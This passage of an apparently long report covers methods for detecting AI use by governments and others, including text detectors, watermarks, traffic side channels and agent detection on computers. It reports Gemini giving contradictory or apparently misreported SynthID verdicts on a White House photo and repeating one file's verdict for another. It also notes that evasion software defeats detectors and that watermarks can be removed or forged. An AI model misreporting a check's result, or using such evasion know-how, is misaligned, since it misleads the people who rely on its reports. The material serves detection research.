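|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, internet regulator | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
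| Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| DARPA, US military research agency (news) | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Federal Register, US official journal | 86 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chinese State Council documents | 19 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Chinese official policy commentary | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
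| Chinese ministry documents | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| White House science office (news) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

Pooling the sources with equal weight gives 0.05 for the United States (interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for China (0.02 to 0.12). With this weighting, five White House releases count as much as 86 Federal Register documents. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the study does not show that one government uses AI more than the other.

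The researchers report statistically significant signs of AI in the first four sources in the table, whose intervals exclude zero. A source passes this test once Pangram has found AI text in only about four of its documents, whether or not those detections were correct. The researchers computed each source's interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from its documents many times, with repeats allowed, and averaging each one. If Pangram found AI text in *k* of a source's *n* documents, a new sample misses all of them with probability (1 − k/n)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵏ. That probability drops below 2.5% when *k* reaches four, so the interval excludes zero.

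The better evidence is the comparison with 2021, when the same detector found almost no AI-written text in the same sources. Pangram reports strong performance in Chinese, but there has been little independent validation, and Desai and colleagues measured false positives only in English. The 495 Chinese documents from 2021 provide a small test, which suggests that Pangram seldom flags official Chinese prose by mistake. This test doesn't measure how much AI-written Chinese Pangram misses, so the Chinese figures could be too low.

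Pangram helped fund the study with a grant. The company benefits if researchers find its product useful for monitoring governments, and the study did not include a check with a second detector. But the documents are public, so anyone with access to another detector could repeat the test.

Atkinson and O'Bryan see signs of AI writing closer to policy in China, where the internet regulator writes the rules for chatbots, than in the United States, where the signs are in essays and publicity. Their data make this difference doubtful. The regulator's sample mixes rules with news and commentary from eleven sections of its website, and the fully AI-written example they print, from 2026, is a commentary praising a new policy. Formal documents from China's ministries and State Council, like the Federal Register, show almost no AI text. A simpler reading is that people in both countries use chatbots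 for essays, news and commentary before they use them for legal texts, though the official Chinese policy commentary, at 0.01, does not fit this reading.

The American results cover *Military Review* and DARPA, which both belong to the Department of Defense, a department the official inventory does not cover. But serving officers and outside researchers write most of the journal's essays, so AI text in them does not necessarily mean that the army has deployed AI.

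### Objections to the counts

A long-standing complaint about AI detectors is that they mistake the careful, plain English of non-native writers for AI-written text, and Liang and colleagues found such a bias in 2023. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested for this bias in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Half of the admissions cycles studied came before ChatGPT. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from those cycles, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. By 2025, 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed with high confidence as AI-written. This gap is therefore more likely to reflect a difference in AI use than bias in the detector. The results are reassuring about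 current detectors, but only for English text by people who write well enough to apply to such a programme.

Human writing edited by AI is a harder case for detectors. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of published abstracts without adding content. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The model's instructions were to rewrite the abstracts, not just correct their grammar, so these figures do not show how detectors treat text that has only been spell-checked. Still, they confirm that a detector responds to wording and cannot establish whose ideas a text contains.

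Researchers disagree on what to call human text that a model has edited. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and in one of their datasets the lightest edits change about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Readers need to know which rule each total follows before comparing them.

A third objection is that people may be picking up chatbot vocabulary from reading so much of it. Tests on old texts cannot settle this, because they measure how often a detector errs on the prose of 2015 or 2021, not on what people write now. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, including 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts. They suspect that the detector reacts to long and academic words. Yet it flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts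 from 2013 to 2015, so theological prose alone does not explain the higher rate. Either theologians now use chatbots more than chemists do, or their own English has changed, but the data do not show which. Desai and colleagues had a similar difficulty with recent news, where Gemini flagged 0.5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human. A proper test needs new writing by people who were observed as they wrote.

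Some writers also try to avoid detection. Karr and colleagues found that software made for this purpose works well against both detectors, and The Decoder reports that detection rates fall when a model imitates a particular author. Isley and colleagues point out that detectors are already set to miss some AI text to avoid false accusations, so most totals are probably too low. The counts measure AI use that nobody has tried to hide, and an agency determined to hide its use could do so.

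### Totals and single accusations

These problems matter less when investigators estimate the total number of AI-written documents than when they accuse someone of using AI in a particular one. An investigator who knows roughly how often the detector wrongly flags human writing can subtract the expected number of false positives without knowing which documents they are. The same archive from before ChatGPT shows how often the detector flags human writing in that institution's style. Missed AI text makes the total too low. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, list a reliable detection method and a baseline among the first requirements for any such measurement. Archives of official documents are an unusually good source for the baseline.

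For a single document, there is no baseline to subtract. The flag is either right or wrong, and its reliability depends on a base rate that varies between offices. Testing more documents by the same person may not help, because a writer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will be wrongly flagged every time. Russell and colleagues therefore open with a disclaimer that they do not assert who or what wrote any article, though they later name newspapers and an advice column as examples. Atkinson and O'Bryan would use a rising score to decide where to investigate further, for example by searching purchase records or interviewing staff.

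In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was ridiculed for it. The author was not found to have committed misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta*'s method was only a few months premature, and given the error rates they report, a flag from the latest models would be serious evidence. But it would not show whether the author had drafted the story with a chatbot or only polished it with one. To answer such questions, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the writer's own explanation, but outsiders can seldom obtain these from a government department.

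## Watermarks and origin labels as evidence, 2023 to 2026

AI-text detectors judge a text by its style, so they can make mistakes when a person writes like a chatbot. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company makes its generator add to whatever it produces, and a program built to find that pattern can look for it regardless of style. For text, an investigator can calculate how often a false match will occur by chance, instead of measuring that rate on documents from before ChatGPT.

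### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that *BiMark* (2025), a paper on a later watermark, describes as pioneering. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose each one from a vocabulary of about 50,000 or more. The watermark changes how the model makes that choice:

1. The program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number.
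2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. The model picks the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to write "big" or "large" and only "large" is green, it will write "large" about 88% of the time. After "Barack", though, "Obama" is so much more likely than any other token that the model will write it even if it is red. The green and red lists change at every token, so the watermark does not favour the same words throughout.

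Anyone who has the key can check a text without access to the model. The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. A person who does not know the lists will hit green tokens only by chance, at a rate equal to the green list's share of the vocabulary, γ. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance deviation. With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 unmarked tokens should have about 100 green ones, give or take 7. If it has 130, then z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by chance, while an exact calculation gives about one in 75,000.

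Odds of one in 90,000 are convincing for a single document that an investigator already had reason to suspect, but less convincing for one found by searching a large archive.

| Green tokens out of 200 | z | Chance for one unmarked text | False flags expected in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.8 | 1 in 430 | 2,300 |
| 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 | 11 |
| 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million | 0.01 |

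If only 20 documents in the million carry the mark, and the detector finds them all with a threshold of 130, about a third of its flags will still be wrong. Raising the threshold to 140 eliminates nearly all the wrong flags. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, this would have missed few additional marked texts, because their marked texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green ones on average. With a threshold of about 128, they detected 98.4% of some 500 marked texts. The texts they missed were mostly predictable passages, often human writing that the model had memorised and repeated nearly word for word.

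The calculation assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green. But if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes "Barack Obama" 40 times in an article adds 40 green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this. Official documents are full of set phrases, so an investigator would need to know that the detector does this.

### Text marks in commercial chatbots

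SynthID, Google's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video, uses a similar principle for text. Dathathri and colleagues described the text method in *Nature* in 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens, a secret key gives each a score, and the candidates compete in rounds until one is left. The detector checks whether the text's tokens have unusually high scores.

Other companies followed when EU law began to require marking. Anthropic started marking the output of its chatbot Claude worldwide in August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic based its text watermark on Google's, while OpenAI built its own, called textGrain.

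OpenAI's watermark performs much worse than the one in the 2023 experiments. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI detects about 80% of marked 200-token passages when it sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. At that setting, a search of a million unmarked passages would produce about 10,000 false flags. Investigators could require a higher score, but they would then miss more of the marked text. The watermark may perform worse partly because a company selling a chatbot has to keep the bonus small to protect the quality of its prose, and because today's models put more probability on a single next word than the small model tested in 2023 did.

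On these figures, a commercial watermark could be a worse test of a short passage than the detector Pangram. Pangram's error rates in the largest test were far lower, although that test used different material. But a watermark also points to a particular company's model.

Public notices are especially hard to check for watermarks. Claude's watermark may fail on short or factual passages, as Kanchwala explains in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*. A notice made up of dates, addresses and the names of laws leaves few word choices that could carry the watermark.

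Outsiders also need access to a detector. Anthropic had not published any detection tools when it announced its watermark in August, according to *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI explains in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it decided to give researchers access first. A journalist might therefore be unable to test a suspicious press release even if it carried a watermark.

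### Marks in pictures and signed records

SynthID adds its mark to a picture after the generator has finished. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network called an encoder, which alters the picture in ways people cannot see, and a decoder that checks for the alteration. Because the encoder is separate from the generator, it can mark the output of any image model. Google designed the mark to survive ordinary handling such as compression and resizing. The mark can also carry a payload, a short code that could distinguish one model or customer from another. But Google's published sample result includes only the statement that the file "was made or edited with Google AI."

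Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with its rivals by setting each method to a false positive rate of 0.1%. Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome now handle over a million requests a day. With a 0.1% false positive rate, every million requests could produce up to 1,000 false alarms. But the benchmark tested a version offered to partners, so the public service's error rate may differ.

Until recently, most people could check a file for SynthID only in Google's own products, such as Search, Chrome and the chatbot Gemini, or on OpenAI's verification page. Gemini allows about ten image checks a day and recognises only Google's marks, while OpenAI's page recognised only OpenAI's. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a website, SynthID Detector, to everyone. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the site also finds marks in media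 made with AI from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and that Google plans to add Apple. The site does not check text. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google confirmed to Simons (2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*) that the site can't be used without one. An investigator must therefore give the file to a company whose product may be under investigation.

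The other common label is a signed record of a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, sets the standard for these records, which companies call Content Credentials. Software or a camera attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, and the company behind it signs the record cryptographically. If someone later alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches and checking the file produces an error. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that errors can also occur without tampering, such as from a bug in the program that wrote the record or an outdated version of the standard.

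| | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the pixels, the sound or the choice of words | In data attached to the file |
| What it can establish | A participating generator made or edited the file | Which tools, including cameras, made and edited the file |
| Who can read it | Only people with access to the company's detector | Anyone with compatible software |
| How it gets lost | Through heavy alteration, or because the marked part was too small | Whenever a copy leaves the attached data behind |
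| What makes forgery difficult | Secrecy of the key or detector | The signature |

An investigator can learn much more from a signed record, but the record seldom lasts. Gowal and colleagues observe that people often strip such data from files by accident. A screenshot, for instance, is a new file without the record.

### The White House photograph

On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer arrested over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong looked composed in the photograph. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version on X in which she was sobbing. The post did not disclose the change, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

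The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) initially reported that someone had altered the photo with Google's AI. Following Google's instructions, reporters had asked Gemini to check the photo for Google's SynthID watermark. After publication, Google could not reproduce the result and asked them to try again. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes the three answers Gemini gave.

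| Test | Gemini's answer | SynthID mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| First, with the White House picture, a cropped copy and Noem's version | Google AI had probably made or altered the first two; Noem's seemed to be the original | Yes |
| Second, a few hours later | The White House picture was "an authentic photograph" | No |
| Third, less than an hour after the second | Google AI had not made the picture, though another company's might have | Yes |

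Gemini is a language model that can send a file to the SynthID decoder, but the user sees only Gemini's description of the result, not the decoder's output. The second answer is probably not a SynthID result, since it did not mention the tool and described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits the wrong picture. The first and third answers contradict each other, so either the decoder made a mistake in one of the tests or Gemini misreported a result.

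The reporters could not tell which. They had not kept the exact wording of their first request, but they gave Google the files and enough information to find the tests in its logs. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy but never explained it. The Intercept changed its headline and article on 24 January.

A later fault in Gemini shows that misreporting is a realistic possibility. In July, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) described tests by the fact-checking site Lead Stories. In four chats, Schenk uploaded a genuine photo or video and an AI-generated one, in varying order, and asked about each. Every time, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when asked about the second. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. This fault does not easily explain the January case, because in the first test in that case Gemini gave different verdicts on files in the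 same chat.

Evidence other than SynthID was enough to show that someone had altered the picture. Noem's version showed the same moment without tears, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said she had not cried. Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest, according to the Associated Press (2026). The White House responded through a spokesperson that "the memes will continue" and did not dispute the alteration.

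The investigators established who had published the picture and why. But without a reliable SynthID result, they could not tell whether the person who edited it had used Google's AI, another company's AI, or ordinary photo-editing software.

Anyone who saved the file can now submit it to the separate detector, which gives its result without a chatbot. Finding a mark would support the first answer, but finding none would be only weak evidence against it, because Google warns that small edits may not carry a detectable mark, and the visible change here was to one face.

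### A found mark and a missing one

When the detector itself reports a watermark, that is strong evidence that someone used a particular company's generator. The detector should rarely find a watermark in an unmarked file, and its result does not depend on anyone's opinion of what AI pictures look like. Google's SynthID has helped expose prominent fakes. The Intercept notes one, a picture of federal agents with the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro after his arrest. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* covers another, a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell.

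Even a strong result doesn't show how much of the content AI produced. A genuine photograph retouched with Google's AI can carry the same mark as an invented scene, though the detector can help by highlighting the marked parts of the picture. Text is more ambiguous, because Claude also marks writing that it has only proofread, according to *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026). For example, a minister may have written a statement that carries the mark only because an aide had Claude correct the punctuation.

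A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. In an invented example, investigators check 100 suspicious pictures, 50 of them AI-made. Thirty of the AI-made pictures come from generators that add marks, and the detector finds 27 of those marks. It finds nothing in the other 73 pictures, 23 of which are AI-made. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to about 32%. This assumes that nobody tried to avoid detection. A person who wants to deceive can pick a generator that adds no mark, and a negative result is then no evidence that the picture wasn't made by AI. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can often decide whether it marks its output.

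Marks also disappear when no one is trying to remove them. Detection of OpenAI's text watermark falls from about 80% to 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words, as an official might easily do when revising a draft. In one small test, eWeek's reporter found that OpenAI's checking tool recognised an original ChatGPT picture but not a screenshot of it. Constantin reports that Reuters found a similar weakness in July, when Meta's checker missed cropped versions of pictures made with Meta's AI.

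Forgery makes positive results less reliable, because someone could try to add a watermark to a genuine photograph to discredit it. The formula for z covers only chance matches, so it does not account for forgery. Gowal and colleagues list forgery among the attacks they considered and concede that perfect security is impossible, so they aimed to make the important attacks difficult and expensive. An investigator who finds a watermark on a picture that embarrasses someone powerful should still look for an earlier copy and for witnesses, as The Intercept did.

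### What the law requires companies to mark

The EU's AI Act now requires companies to make the output of their AI generators, old and new, detectable by software. A code of practice, published on 10 June, sets out how companies can comply for audio, images, video and text. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

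Companies have interpreted differently where the duty applies. Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere, while OpenAI's October plan covered ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU first. Customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models could choose whether to turn the watermark on. Under these policies, a statement drafted in Washington would carry a mark if the writer used Claude but not if they used ChatGPT. Differences in the number of marked texts between governments would therefore partly reflect which chatbot each one uses and where its staff work.

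California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to generators with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment moved its start from January to 2 August 2026. It covers pictures, video and audio but not text. As far as technically feasible, providers must embed an unusually detailed hidden disclosure that gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. An investigator could compare that time with other records, much as Amnesty did with entries on an infected phone. Providers must also offer the public a free detection tool. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users the origin data they find in files and must not knowingly remove it, which could help signed records last longer.

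Neither law makes marks useful for detecting every government use of AI. Face-recognition and welfare risk-scoring systems produce no pictures or text for the public, so there is nothing to mark.

### WITNESS and files without marks

When a file has no mark, investigators have to examine the recording itself. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in 2023. The Force passes disputed files from journalists and fact-checkers to media forensics specialists.

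Sam Gregory, WITNESS's executive director, described three of its early cases in a talk that year, all involving audio clips that people had dismissed as AI fakes. For a clip from Sudan, the specialists used a program trained on more than a million synthetic examples and concluded that the recording was almost certainly genuine. They could not reach a conclusion about a clip from West Africa, because it came from Twitter and had background noise. The third was a leaked recording of an Indian politician, who insisted it was fabricated. The specialists built a model of his voice from nearly an hour of other recordings and concluded that at least part of the clip was real.

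A watermark check would not have settled any of these disputes, because many fakes, like genuine recordings, carry no AI watermark. After a negative result, the politician could still have repeated his denial. The analysis that helped required specialists and, in the politician's case, a large collection of his speech, which an investigator is unlikely to have for someone who rarely speaks in public.

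WITNESS has since argued that developers test detection tools under conditions that are too easy. Its TRIED benchmark, published in 2025, proposes judging the tools by how they perform in real cases, including whether local journalists can access them and understand the results. Real cases can be harder because disputed recordings, like the West African clip, often reach investigators only after several rounds of copying and compression.

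## Reading network traffic and device traces, 2024 to 2026

Investigators can use watermarks and AI-text detectors only on published text or pictures. An agency that uses a chatbot only to sort applications or summarise files for its own staff publishes nothing they can test. But its computers still exchange data with the AI provider, and the programs its staff use leave traces on their machines. Researchers have tried to detect AI use from both.

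### Why encrypted answers leak

Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces while the model is still producing it, so that the user can start reading at once. Each piece is often a single token. Encryption hides the text of a piece but not its length, because the usual methods add only a constant amount:

size of encrypted piece = size of text + constant

Suppose the constant is 90 bytes and an observer records packets of 93, 97 and 93 bytes. The pieces then have 3, 7 and 3 characters. If spaces count, that fits "The answer is", along with many other phrases. The time between packets also carries information about the model, because some models produce tokens faster than others.

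In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess whole answers from the lengths of their tokens, the pieces of text that make them up. They reconstructed 27% of the answers and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding filler of random length to each token.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) attempted the easier task of telling whether a conversation was about one chosen topic. They used 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For each model, they trained classifiers on most of this traffic and tested them on phrasings left out of the training data.

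The researchers scored the classifiers with a measure that combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of target conversations found. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models according to the study's table, although the text gives 17. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

In real traffic, conversations about any one topic are rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated detection performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected finding 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision.

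This projection is much less certain than it looks. The published figures fit a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, since one false flag among that many would produce exactly the 10.5% precision that the study reports for several models at 50% recall. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 2,340 conversations could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.16%, or about 16 false flags among the 10,000 unrelated conversations. With only a one-in-five chance of finding the single target, about one flag in 80 would be right. McDonald and Bar Or describe the figures as extrapolations and advise caution.

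### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the leak in June 2025 and tested three defences.

| Defence | How it works | Classifier's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds filler of varying length to each piece | 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Mixes in fake packets, which doubles or triples the traffic | 98.1% to 93.3% |

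All three tests used GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the score remained high.

OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. All the Whisper Leak measurements predate the fixes, so they do not show how much the same services leak now. An investigator who hoped to use the leak would have to measure it again. Defences that protect users from the leak also make it harder for investigators to use.

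### Naming the model from its traffic

Packet patterns may also reveal which model is answering. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a headline balanced accuracy of 97.7%. This is the share of each model's answers that the classifier attributed correctly, averaged over the models.

The candidates were ten open-weight models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Phi. The researchers ran them on their own server and tested no commercial service. They sent each of 60 prompts to each model 100 times, recorded the 60,000 exchanges, and calculated up to 168 features of each one, such as packet sizes and pauses. The classifier had to choose one of the ten names, so it would have misidentified any other model.

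The 97.7% appears only in the paper's summary and introduction. The detailed results are lower for ten models, and they depend on the conditions.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five candidate models | 98.5% |
| Ten candidate models | 95.7% |
| Twenty candidate models | 92.2% |
| Ten models, after extra instructions around each prompt | 69.5%, down from 93.2% |

The last row matters most for an investigator, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model usually adds its own instructions to the customer's request. A classifier trained on plain prompts would then have learned the wrong pattern.

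The smallest burst of data that each model sent hardly varied between answers, but it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that its size may come from closing messages or other data that the server software adds, so the same model might look different at another company. However, the classifier could distinguish two models built on the same version of Qwen, so it was not just recognising their shared design.

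Using only the traffic from the replies, a classifier could tell which of six kinds of task a prompt belonged to, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. This could help investigators find out what a model is being used for, which they usually cannot do from outside, but the classifier had to be trained separately on each model.

### Who can stand on the path

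All these methods require the observer to be somewhere between the user and the AI provider, or on one of their machines.

| Person | What they can record | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a phone or computer | That device's traffic, often including its content | Anything beyond the app firm's server |
| Employee | Traffic of their own work computer, if the employer allows it | Colleagues' computers and the agency's servers |
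| Network operator, such as an IT department or internet provider | Sizes, times and destinations for everyone on the network | The content of encrypted connections |
| Person affected by an agency's decision | Nothing | The whole exchange between the agency and the AI provider |

People can't record the network traffic of an agency that rejects their benefit claim, no matter how much that traffic would reveal. Investigators can probe DNS caches from outside a network, as Citizen Lab did for spyware domains. But this would reveal little about an agency's use of AI, because someone in any large network can be expected to look up ChatGPT's address.

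Device owners can observe their devices' traffic, but they have less need for packet statistics because they can often read the content, as Reversing.works did with the Glovo app. Customers who want to know which model a service uses can also test its answers directly. Traffic analysis is most useful to those who carry other people's data and can't decrypt it, such as internet providers and governments. McDonald and Bar Or worry about these observers, who could use it to find people discussing political dissent or their health.

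An investigator who persuaded a network operator to help prove that an office used a chatbot would collect data that might also reveal what individual employees had asked about. If the investigator only needs to know whether AI was used at all, the operator can often check whether any computer connected to an AI provider's address instead of analyzing packet patterns. This is less intrusive, but it fails if the traffic goes through an intermediary or if the provider shares its addresses with unrelated websites.

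### AI agents on work computers

A device may hold better evidence because it can show which program made a connection. Canale and Soulis studied AI agents on Windows computers. In these programs, a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. They were looking for "shadow AI", which staff use without their organisation's approval. They cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. An agency that answers a records request by saying it uses no AI may therefore be sincere but wrong.

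The taxonomy covers six kinds of trace and nine classes of software, from well-known products such as coding assistants to home-made scripts of a few dozen lines. The evidence can vary a lot, even between two agents observed on the same computer.

| Kind of trace | Claude Code, a commercial agent | Home-made Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name and location | Only the name of Python itself |
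| Running process | Starts command windows | Starts a command window |
| Network | Connected to Anthropic's addresses | Connected to Anthropic's addresses |
| Installation | Editor extension, package and launcher | None |
| Settings | Folders in the user's profile | None |
| History | Recent activity in a project folder | None |

The script is visible only while it runs. It combines an open internet connection with commands on the computer, but ordinary programming tools do the same. Canale and Soulis call a harmless program that behaves like an agent a "behavioural twin". A detector that looks only at behaviour has to flag both the agent and its twin, or neither.

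Their open-source program, Agent Detector, therefore also compares the computer's connections with a list of 184 AI service addresses and names, and looks for signs of 39 known tools. They tested it five times on one computer, using 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were behavioural twins. In the table, a program counts as flagged if Agent Detector flagged it in most of the runs.

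| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The comparison supports the argument about twins, since both behavioural rules flagged all three. It is weaker evidence of Agent Detector's accuracy. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless programs, but with so few programs, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 34%. Canale and Soulis had also corrected Agent Detector using its mistakes on some of these test cases. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs.

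The tests of Agent Detector scanned each agent seconds after it started, when detection is easiest. For providers that share addresses with other websites, the program relies on the computer's own DNS cache to identify the provider. In a separate test, no such connection was recognisable after 295 seconds, even though the agents stayed connected. The program is designed to scan once an hour, so it would usually miss these connections. An agent that connected only intermittently showed up in 15 of 40 scans at random times. Agent Detector also missed a script that had finished before the scan, an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, and one that ran inside Windows' built-in Linux system. Agents that run entirely in the cloud leave nothing on the computer to detect.

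Lists of traces also go out of date. An earlier version of Agent Detector reported leftovers of a GitHub Copilot tool that was not installed, because another Copilot program had started using the same folder. For a similar reason, Amnesty had to withdraw a settings file from its indicators of Pegasus.

Agent Detector's hourly reports add up to a record of when a person works with AI, although the tool does not read prompts or files and shows users a notice when it finds an agent. Canale and Soulis note that French law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring beforehand and, in firms with at least 50 employees, to consult the works council. A civil society group has no right to scan an agency's computers, so it would need a cooperative employer or an official who is willing and legally free to examine their own machine.

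### The model inside Chrome

People can examine their own computers without anyone's permission. In April 2026, the researcher Alexander Hanff found that Google Chrome had downloaded Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the user's own machine, although he had not asked for it. He described the download in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post published on That Privacy Guy.

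Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for automated website tests. Six days later, although no one had typed or clicked anything in it, the profile contained a file of about 4 gigabytes named weights.bin. He then consulted the Mac's log of file changes, which Chrome does not control.

| Time on 24 April | What the Mac recorded |
|---|---|
| 16:38:54 | Chrome created a folder for the model |
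| 16:47:22 | Chrome began unpacking files, including weights.bin |
| 16:53:22 | The model file reached its final folder |

Chrome's own records listed the same version number as the folder and showed that a setting for background downloads was on. Google's update logs showed that a related control file had arrived on 20 April. As with Amnesty's timelines, the separate records make an innocent mix-up unlikely, but they all come from one investigator and one computer. CyberInsider mentions reports from Windows and Linux users, but these reports do not replicate the analysis.

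Whether Google notified users depends on whether its documentation counts as notice. Hanff saw no prompt and no setting that mentioned a download of this size, but PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* points out that Google's documentation says Chrome may download AI models in the background. According to That Privacy Guy, Parisa Tabriz, who heads Chrome at Google, replied that users could opt out. In Hanff's opinion, which is not a legal ruling, the download also broke European privacy law.

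The file shows which model is on the computer but very little about whether or how it is used. Chrome's records indicate that the browser had run the model once to check that it worked. Hanff reports that the prominent "AI Mode" button sends queries to Google's servers instead of using this model, so it would be wrong to conclude from the file that Chrome processed those queries on the computer.

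### Agents that visit websites

Website owners can also look for AI agents, because an agent that browses the web has to contact their servers. The easiest visitors to recognise are those that identify themselves. OpenAI's crawlers, for example, often include their name in the user agent, a line of text that browsers and bots send with each request and that ordinary server logs record. Anyone can fake this line, so researchers have looked for features that are harder to change.

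Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built decoy websites at a random web address that ordinary users had no reason to visit. In early 2026 they sent six AI agents to the sites, along with older automation tools and their own browsers. Because they had arranged the visits, they knew which agent, tool or browser had made each one. They then trained a program to recognise the visitor from different kinds of information.

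| Information used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Internet address and its network | 60% |
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser details, mostly collected by a script on the page | 93% |
| Everything | 99% |

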